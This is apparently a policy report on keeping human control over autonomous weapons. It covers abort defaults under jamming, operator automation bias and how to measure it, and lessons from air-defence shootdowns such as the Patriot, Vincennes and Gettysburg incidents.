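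|---|---|---|
| None | 35 s | None |
| Within 300 m of the target | 25 s | 12 s |
| Over the whole approach | None | 40 s |

In a test near Kyiv described by WhoWhatWhy, an employee of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law asked for a dive from 200 metres at an old car. The operator locked on, the drone took over and dived, and the operator used the working link to abort the attack just before impact. If the car had been beside a Russian jammer with a radius of 200 to 300 metres, the drone would have been out of contact from the moment it locked on. A test without jamming therefore doesn't establish that an operator can abort in combat.

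CSIS reports that target recognition in combat has improved from about 300 metres to 1 km on average. Locking on from farther away gives the pilot more time to change their mind, but only if the link to the drone survives. Under wide-area jamming, the drone flies for longer with nobody able to stop it.

Jamming can be countered without autonomy. Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't block. The cable has drawbacks, but it keeps the operator in contact with the drone until the end of its flight.

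### Whether to abort or continue when the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It can break off the attack, keep flying without attacking, or carry on with the attack.

VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian targeting systems, combines the last two. CSIS describes a "cruise control" mode, which the pilot switches on when jamming begins. The drone holds its height, speed and direction until it crosses the jammed zone, and then the pilot resumes the search for a target. Once the pilot locks on to a target, the drone completes the attack even if the link fails.

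The case for letting a weapon continue its attack despite jamming is strongest after lock-on. A person has already looked at the target and chosen it, and loses only the ability to cancel during the last seconds. Someone may step out of the targeted vehicle with raised hands in that time, but artillery crews accept a similar risk every time they fire. Aborting at the first sign of jamming would also let a cheap portable jammer defeat every attack.

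Continuing after the link fails is much harder to defend if no person has yet chosen a target. A drone that then selects one by itself moves to level 5 on Sharkey's scale, and the enemy can cause this by switching on a jammer, so the commander no longer controls when supervision ends. The safest default for such a weapon is to break off the attack. A commander who wants it to continue should have to judge the attack lawful on the assumption that the link will fail.

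Some designs have no link, so the choice does not arise. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia flew in a group of about six, and Meduza reports that none was transmitting radio signals. According to Kryzhanivska, some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the ability to operate where the signal is lost is one of the main military attractions of such weapons.

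The Ukrainian company DevDroid has chosen the opposite default for its remotely controlled machine guns, which detect and track people automatically. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a company representative says the guns have no automatic firing option because the software might mistake a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian. Such guns presumably stop firing when they lose contact with their operator. The company can enable automatic fire but wants more experience first, so an assessor should check the setting on the gun in use.

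### When stopping is worse than continuing

A stop button helps only if stopping is safe. The ICRC calls this the problem of "safe takeover". An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that brakes to a halt on a busy motorway may cause a crash. Handing control back can also be dangerous. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot without knowing the aircraft's current state may lose control of it. The ICRC cites the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009.

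Stopping a weapon can also be dangerous. A drone that aborts its attack over a town still carries explosives and has to come down somewhere. An interceptor that destroys itself drops debris. A crew that shuts down the whole battery to save one friendly jet leaves the base exposed to any threat flying behind the jet.

The decision window should therefore end at the last moment when stopping is safe, which may come well before the last moment when stopping is possible. If the drone in the example needs 400 metres to turn away and reach an empty field, the pilot's time to abort when there is no jamming falls from 35 seconds to 21.

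When no human can intervene safely, the ICRC recommends relying on a built-in fail-safe. The designer then has to work out the safe state in advance. A munition searching for trucks may be able to climb and return to base, but a gun defending a crewed ship may have no safe state, because both firing and holding fire can kill people.

### What civilian rules require

Civilian regulators have dealt with these problems for decades. The robot and autopilot rules in the table date from 2012 and are the ones the ICRC described in 2019. The rules for cars are from 2026.

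| Machine | What a person must be able to do | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot | Press an emergency stop that overrides all other controls | Stay off until someone resets it, keep hold of a dangerous load if the power fails, and stop if anyone enters the guarded area |
| Aircraft autopilot | Disconnect it quickly, from either pilot's seat | Cause no unsafe condition when a pilot overrides it by force |
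| Automated car with a fallback user | Take over when the car asks | Check that the user is ready, and bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds |

Cars have changed the most since the ICRC report. In 2019, regulators generally allowed self-driving cars on public roads only for testing, with a driver who could always take back control. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

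The rules distinguish between two kinds of system, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle software. One kind needs a fallback user who resumes control on request. The car must verify that this person is ready before it hands over, and if they do not respond it must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". The other kind needs no fallback user. Late changes to one of the texts, UN Regulation 185, amended its fallback requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, so details may differ from early summaries.

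When no person supervises an automated driving system, the manufacturer must show that it drives well enough. The draft regulation adopted in January required a system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform on real roads (UN News, 2026).

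Civilian regulators no longer insist on a human who can take over the driving. Defenders of autonomous weapons could cite this as a precedent, but weapons rarely meet the conditions that apply to cars. Carmakers can collect evidence from millions of ordinary journeys on roads where nobody is trying to deceive the car, and a car can usually reach a safe state by slowing down and pulling over.

The rules also differ when the human doesn't respond. An automated car must make itself safe, whereas a weapon at Sharkey's level 4 attacks. Under the civilian rule, a weapon that hunts for targets would always cancel its attack if it got no response.

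### The cost of a guaranteed delay

The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always receives an alert and has enough time to intervene or authorise the attack before it begins. The drawbacks of that guarantee depend on the target.

A munition that finds a parked truck can circle for a minute while someone studies the video. Circling uses some fuel, risks the munition being shot down and requires a working link. If the link fails, only calling off the attack guarantees that the munition won't hit a target no one has checked.

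During a 15-second delay, an incoming missile travelling at 300 metres per second comes 4.5 km closer. Including the 4 seconds of processing, it is 9.3 km away when the battery fires, and the crew still has 24 seconds to fire again if the interceptor misses. At 900 metres per second, the missile covers 13.5 km during the delay alone. This is more than the 13 km between detection and the last decision, so a battery with a guaranteed 15-second delay could never fire at it in time.

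### ICRAC's exemption for incoming projectiles

For such cases ICRAC proposed a narrow exemption years before Amoroso and Tamburrini published their exception for defensive weapons. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, would ban autonomous weapons in general but allow some systems that intercept missiles and shells, on these conditions:

- The system is strictly defensive and protects a vehicle or place with people in it.
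- Human reactions are too slow for an effective response.
- An accountable human supervises it, with adequate information and as much time as possible to abort.
- Where a human could react, the system waits for a decision until "imperative safety reasons" compel it to fire.
- It never attacks people autonomously.

The duty to wait is the most useful part because it makes the decision window determine when the battery may fire by itself. The battery would have to give the operator up to 39 seconds against the object at 300 metres per second, and 10 seconds against the faster one. In both cases it would still fire if the operator did not respond, as at level 4, but it could not fire early merely because it was ready.

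Waiting until the last moment means giving up a second shot. If each interceptor hits 70% of the time (an invented figure) and misses are independent, two shots stop 91% of missiles, compared with 70% for one. A crew under attack would reasonably call that difference an imperative safety reason. Suppose it takes ten seconds to check whether the first interceptor has hit and to prepare another. Reserving that time would leave the operator 29 seconds against the slower object, still enough for one decision, but almost no time against the faster one. Gubrud and Altmann do not say how many shots a defender may reserve time for, and a treaty would have to specify this.

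The ban on attacking people has the same gap as Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception, because a battery that mistakes a returning jet for a missile fires at a pilot, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns. Here too, commanders would need to keep crewed aircraft out of the area unless tests show that the system can distinguish them from missiles.

Whether the necessity condition is met depends partly on staffing. A single propeller-driven drone in the example gives the operator more than four minutes, so the battery would have to wait for a human. Forty arriving together would take one operator ten minutes to judge, which is too slow, but three operators could judge them all in time. An army that posts only one operator has created much of the necessity itself, and the exemption should not cover it unless it can show that it had nobody else to post.

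## Test whether operators catch the machine's errors

An operator who has 39 seconds to judge a track may use only three. If the machine has been right all week, approving its next proposal without calling the control tower feels reasonable and usually does no harm. An assessor can calculate the decision window from the weapon's specifications, but finding out whether operators use it well requires giving them wrong proposals and measuring the share they reject, called the catch rate.

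### Why supervisors with enough time still miss errors

According to the ICRC, automation bias, loss of situational awareness and the moral buffer can make supervision fail even when the operator has enough time and a working stop button.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on the returning jet. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. If the battery's software classifies a slow drone as a bird, a crew that relies on alerts may never look at the track.

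People lose situational awareness when they watch a task instead of doing it. An operator who plots every track knows where each one came from, while one who only receives alerts has to work that out after the alert appears. An operator who only receives alerts may also be out of practice. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) cites research linking heavy automation to a loss of skill.

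Cummings introduced the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that a computer can put between people and the harm they do. The operator comes to feel that the computer made the decision, especially if colleagues treat it as an authority. One of Cummings's examples is a military planning program whose help function was a cheerful cartoon dog. Part of the argument rests on Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an authority figure told people to give someone else what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see the other person and only 35% when they could not. These experiments tested the effect of distance from a victim and did not involve a computer.

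Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested the effect of a computer more directly by having 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

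People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others, and felt that they had understood and contributed to it less. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. This finding is relevant to Sharkey's level 3, where the machine proposes one target for approval, but the comparison is imperfect. Participants could not save the drone by rejecting the only available action, and they rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. An operator at level 3 still has a real choice, because rejecting the target prevents an attack.

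Operators can also take the blame for accidents over which they had limited control, which Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". An operator who felt too little responsibility before an attack can still get too much of the blame afterwards.

### Fast judgement and missing evidence

Sharkey explains automation bias by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. Deliberate reasoning is slow and needs attention and memory, so stress easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning is fast and always starts first. People can override it when a situation is new to them, but a screen that looks just like yesterday's gives them no reason to. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Sharkey lists four properties that make automatic reasoning a poor way to judge targets:

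- It neglects ambiguity and suppresses doubt, so something that might be a target seems certain to be one.
- It invents causes and intentions to connect fragments of information.
- It tends to accept suggestions and to favour information that confirms them.
- It relies on the evidence in view and ignores evidence that is absent.

Sharkey illustrates the last property with a man who looks hostile because he is firing a rifle. A quick look around might reveal that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. An operator could study a close-up of the man for a minute without learning this, so the extra time helps only if they think to move the camera.

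These are general findings about human judgement. The only experiment with a weapons interface that Sharkey's guidelines describe is the one on Tomahawk missiles.

### The Tomahawk experiment

The US Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, someone would have to choose which missile to send. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested a paper version of the operator's screen on 64 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. The students had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz, which six others failed.

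Each student made one choice with the computer's advice and one without. The advice ranked three possible missiles by how well they suited the target. For half of the students, a piece of intelligence that the computer could not take into account made its recommendation wrong.

Students decided faster with the advice, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.222). They gave significantly more wrong answers when the advice was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, so chance would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time). Cummings and Guerlain therefore left recommendations out of the next prototype. The computer would list the missiles that could reach the target, and the operator would choose among them.

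This is weak evidence for rejecting level 3. The students chose from a ranked list, which is closer to level 2, and they were choosing a missile for a target somebody else had already picked. They were also novices who used the advice only once. Cummings and Guerlain do not separately compare students who got wrong advice with students who got none, which would have been the clearest test of whether the advice did harm.

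They cite a study of pilots dealing with ice in flight. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with none, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. Cummings describes an experiment in which people monitored gauges while performing a second task. Of 40 participants, 39 followed wrong instructions from the computer, although they had contrary evidence and could have checked it.

### Identifying aircraft with advice from an AI

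*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged whether ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each.

In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still in training.

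Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. These rates measure reliance on advice rather than error, because about half of the advice was correct.

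Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In rounds where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group. Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

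The result is encouraging, but it does not establish that military training was the cause. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52%, and they knew more about AI. The statistical model adjusts for both differences but not for the three years between the two surveys, during which AI tools became far more common. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

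The 8.3% figure also does not mean that operators would catch about 92% of a machine's errors. Every participant identified the aircraft before seeing any advice, so they already had their own answer to defend. An operator who reviews a machine's proposals sees the machine's answer first.

### When people trust the machine too little

Rejecting good advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can be as deadly as accepting bad advice if it lets a missile through. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that people trust a system less once they have seen it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. A crew may therefore trust the system too much until its first visible mistake and too little afterward.

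In the West Point study, both cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of their trials and the public did so in 45.1%, so whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

These percentages are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, and they report 516 such trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four ninths of them, which makes only about 524 rounds with any advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to switch. If so, the estimates of how often people gave in to wrong advice are too low for both groups, though the gap between the groups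 would probably remain.

Kahn and colleagues cite the real case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system identified the aircraft correctly and the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Cummings puts more of the blame on the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing away. An assessor who finds operators rejecting good advice should therefore check whether their displays are at fault before concluding that the operators distrust the machine.

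### What reduces the errors

Making people answer for their decisions has some of the best experimental support. In a flight simulation that Cummings describes, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both omission and commission, and performed better overall. An army could easily do the same by requiring operators to give a short reason for each approval. This is fair only if they have the time and information to form a reason. Otherwise they may be blamed for failures they had little control over, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

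The evidence on whether training reduces automation bias is mixed. Cummings cites one source that recommends training and one experiment with conflicting results. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) draws on the experience of 49 specialists to recommend continuous training in how people interact with AI, but does not measure how much such training helps.

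Telling people how far to trust a system can influence their decisions if they pay attention. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in training. Among the young members of the public, the rates barely differed (11.7% and 11.4%). But this information described the adviser in general and did not include its uncertainty about a particular aircraft, which a confidence score on a targeting screen is supposed to show.

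According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs get users to question the output and verify it independently. One way to do this would be to have operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer, as in the aircraft experiment. This takes time, so it is more suitable for a target like a parked rocket launcher than for an incoming missile.

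Delays and second reviewers are popular proposals, but a search up to early December 2026 found no experiment that tested either on a targeting task. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, favour tools that add friction to a decision so that operators think more critically about whether to trust the machine. A countdown alone would delay the decision without giving the operator anything to check. Cummings points to research on "social loafing", which finds that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it. With two reviewers, each may assume that the other has looked properly.

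### Measure the catch rate

An army can find out how well its own operators do by hiding known errors in an exercise. The proposals should come from a simulated feed, so that approving a false target cannot lead to a real strike. The test needs several precautions:

1. Use mistakes that the machine really made in trials, in the kind of terrain and weather where the army will use it. An obvious school bus would make the test too easy.
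2. Mix them with correct proposals, and do not tell operators how many errors there are or when to expect them.
3. Count the correct proposals that operators reject, since someone who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.
4. Include some targets or threats that the machine fails to report, to test for errors of omission.
5. Give the same proposals to experts with unlimited time. If they can't find the errors either, the screen lacks the necessary information, and more vigilance won't help.

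Examiners can also pause the exercise without warning, cover the screen and ask the operator where each track came from. The answers indicate the operator's situational awareness before an alert arrives.

Suppose operators reject 18 of 60 wrong proposals. The catch rate is 18 ÷ 60 = 30%. With so few errors, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range:

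(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.30, n is 60, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 20% to 43%. The test would need about 320 wrong proposals to narrow the interval to roughly five percentage points either way.

The formula treats the 60 decisions as independent, which they are not if the same few people made them. An average can also hide large differences between operators. If five operators each catch 60% of the machine's errors and five catch none, the group's average is 30%, and the army should take the second five off the task until they improve.

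### What a 30% catch rate achieves

Suppose the machine makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine proposes | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer rejects | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Reviewer approves | 70 | 855 | 925 |

Of the 925 proposals the human reviewer approves, 70 (7.6%) are wrong, compared with 10% without review. The reviewer prevents 30 wrongful attacks but also blocks 45 rightful ones.

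In general, if e is the share of proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects, then

share of approvals that are wrong = e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

If the reviewer caught 20% of the errors, the low end of the interval, 8.6% of approvals would be wrong. If the reviewer caught 43%, the high end, 6.3% would be wrong. The reviewer would have to catch about 91% of the errors to bring that share down to 1%.

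A second reviewer with the same abilities, working independently and able to veto any proposal, would raise the catch rate to 1 − 0.7² = 51%. The pair would reject nearly 10% of the correct proposals, and 5.7% of their approvals would be wrong. If the second reviewer just goes along with the first, the share of wrong approvals stays at 7.6%.

An increase in the machine's proposals can cancel the gain from review. If commanders feel safe enough with a reviewer in place to let the machine make 1,500 proposals instead of 1,000, at the same error rate, the reviewer will approve 105 wrong ones. Without review, the original 1,000 proposals would have caused 100 wrongful attacks.

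Review achieves even less where real targets are rare. The vehicle detector described earlier raised about 147 alarms, about 100 of them for civilian vehicles. A reviewer with the same catch rate would approve attacks on about 70 civilian vehicles and 45 military ones, so 61% of the approved attacks would be wrong, compared with 68% of the alarms. But a reviewer who met so many false alarms would probably become suspicious and catch more of them.

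### Why rare errors are harder to catch

When the machine is nearly always right, by contrast, operators come to see checking as wasted effort. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who reviews 50 a day meets an error about once in four working weeks, and approving everything would be correct 99.9% of the time. A review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

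A more accurate machine is still an improvement. Even if the catch rate fell to 10%, the reviewer would approve only about 0.9 wrong proposals per 1,000, compared with 70 in the earlier example. The army could reasonably defend such a weapon by citing the machine's accuracy, but the reviewer would contribute almost nothing to the weapon's overall accuracy.

The catch rate is also hard to measure because errors are rare. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, an exercise with 60 errors would need 60,000 proposals, which would take 60 operators four working weeks at 50 proposals each per day. Examiners will be tempted to insert errors far more often, but operators who have just found two mistakes will look harder for a third. Testing at two rates, such as one error in ten and one in 100, partly solves this problem. If operators catch 50% of errors at the first rate and 30% at the second, the assessor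 should expect them to catch less than 30% when errors are rarer still.

Exercises may overstate vigilance for other reasons too. Operators usually know that someone is scoring them, and being answerable for their decisions reduces automation bias, as the flight simulation showed. They are also likely to be better rested than in war, and the exercise ends before they get bored. But some people may take more care when lives are at stake. Inserting unannounced errors into ordinary training shifts over several months would remove some of these distortions.

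Records from real operations can show whether operators do as well in the field as in the exercise. The reviewer in the example rejected 75 of 1,000 proposals. If operators in the field reject only 10 of 1,000 and the machine still makes 100 errors, they catch at most 10% of those errors, even if every rejection is correct.

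## Compare the design with known air-defence accidents

Exercises only approximate how crews behave in war, so an assessor should also compare the weapon with systems that have shot down the wrong aircraft. Air defence has the longest record of such accidents. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, trace modern short-range systems with automatic modes to the late 1970s and count at least 89 armed forces that use air-defence systems of some kind.

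### A Tornado that matched the profile of a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The computer identified such missiles partly by their flight path and partly by the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado jet descending to land also met those criteria.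 The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The inquiry found several contributing causes:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
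- The people who planned the aircraft's return route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.
- Crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on false alarms.

The case closely resembles the invented example of the jet with a broken transponder at the air base, but the operator in that example had a flight schedule and a telephone line to the tower. The Patriot crew had a minute and almost nothing to check the computer's classification against. Waiting might still have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

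The summary lists "autonomous" operation among the causes. Here the word means that the battery was working without a direct connection to headquarters, not that the launcher fired by itself.

### An order to get ready that launched a missile

In April 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly, according to The Register (2004). Sharkey's guidelines for ICRAC misdate the two shootdowns to 2004.

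*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the second one happened. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of crew vigilance after the accidents. Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, as at Sharkey's level 3. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, as at level 4.

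After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its own seeker to search for the reported ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

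Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. In both cases, nobody decided to attack. The precaution had turned a routine order into the last human decision before firing. An assessor should therefore ask what each order does in each mode and check that the crew knows.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

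Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a Cold War system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, which are much easier to misidentify. Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and crews were initially instructed not to use it that way. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. The Army came out of the war confident in the mode, then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

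Hawley warned against this course in 1992 and so has a stake in the explanation. But the British inquiry also criticised crew training, and the Army's own board found that the training relied too much on "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

### The Vincennes: correct altitude, wrong aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Bode and Watts, who draw on the Pentagon's investigation, write that the airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47 and that the captain decided to fire at 10:51.

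The crew mistook the climbing airliner for a descending Iranian F-14 fighter, although the ship's Aegis combat system displayed its altitude correctly. Kahn and colleagues overstate the system's role when they say it identified the aircraft. According to the Pentagon's investigators, Aegis could not determine aircraft types, so the crew had to make that judgement.

The system's design also made it easier to get the airliner's altitude wrong. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then automatically changed the number to 4131 to match another American ship's label. It gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft. The officer responsible for air defence could have exposed the error by checking the display, but did not.

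The frigate USS Sides did not have Aegis but received the same radar data through a data link. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter and held fire, so a correct judgement was possible with the same data in the same time. The comparison does not establish that Aegis caused the error, because the crew of the Vincennes were also in a gunfight. The Navy later spent seven years on research that led to changes in the Aegis displays.

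### The Gettysburg: several sources failed together

The most recent case with a published inquiry happened in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Two American F/A-18s were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman when the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook them for anti-ship missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement and fired at them. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed the first jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

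The crew had lost several ways of telling friend from enemy. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network that ships and jets use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had failed repeatedly over the previous weeks. The early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble, and the ship had reduced its own radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that its helicopter could land, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working, and people on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

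The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames the cruiser's lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us".

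The published accounts attribute the shots to the captain's decision, not to an automatic mode. Investigators found that the decision was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and the Navy removed the captain from command.

Two cases from 2026 are less useful for judging air-defence systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter probably shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March. On 4 December another American aircraft shot down an F-16 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). In both cases a pilot, rather than a crew supervising a missile battery, seems to have made the error, and no inquiry into either has been published.

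### Six shootdowns compared

Two other airliner shootdowns belong in the comparison, although less is known about the crews that fired the missiles. A Russian-made Buk system destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and an Iranian Tor-M1 destroyed Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

| Aircraft | Deaths | Mistaken for | Who or what launched the missile | Time to decide |
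|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | F-14 fighter | The crew, on the captain's decision | About 4 minutes |
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Anti-radiation missile | The crew, according to the British inquiry | About 1 minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Ballistic missile | Automatic mode, after an order to make launchers ready | Not reported |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | 298 | Probably a Ukrainian military transport | Unclear | Not reported |
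| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 176 | Cruise missile | The crew, according to Iran | About 10 seconds |
| F/A-18, 2024 | 0 | Anti-ship missile | The crew, on the captain's decision | Not reported |

The weapon clearly fired in automatic mode in only one of the six cases. The Tornado shootdown may be a second, because Hawley writes that the Patriots remained in automatic mode afterwards, which suggests they were already in it. A human decision to fire did not protect the aircraft in at least three of the other cases. More time did not reliably help either, since the Vincennes crew had four minutes.

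Isolation is a more common factor. The crew that shot down the Tornado, the Buk crew and the Tor crew all worked with little or no connection to a wider air picture. According to Iran, the Tor operator tried to ask headquarters for permission to fire, but the request did not get through. An assessor should therefore find out what a crew is allowed to do when its connection fails, even if a human must approve every shot.

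### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has made human control "meaningless" because operators lack the time and understanding to deliberate about a target, and each task that engineers hand to the machine leaves operators less to do. Bode and Watts also argue that by treating these systems as unproblematic for decades, states have created an unspoken norm that a minimal human role is acceptable. This norm could undercut a treaty that requires meaningful control.

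The evidence comes from the accidents and from a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems, compiled from open sources that include manufacturers' marketing. Many of the short-range systems reportedly need only about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode, but this figure measures how fast the machine can act, not how long an operator has to decide.

Patriot's history supports the argument better. The Army first told crews not to use automatic mode against ordinary aircraft, but by 2003 it was using that mode where many friendly jets were flying. American rules required "positive human control" throughout. Hawley says that nobody clearly defined the phrase and that, in practice, "a warm body" at the console could satisfy it.

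But accidents have also made the standard stricter. After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the Air Force still controlled their shots in 2017. The Army added further checks before launch and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Bode and Watts acknowledge such changes in tactics but object that armed forces have not reconsidered whether to keep adding autonomy.

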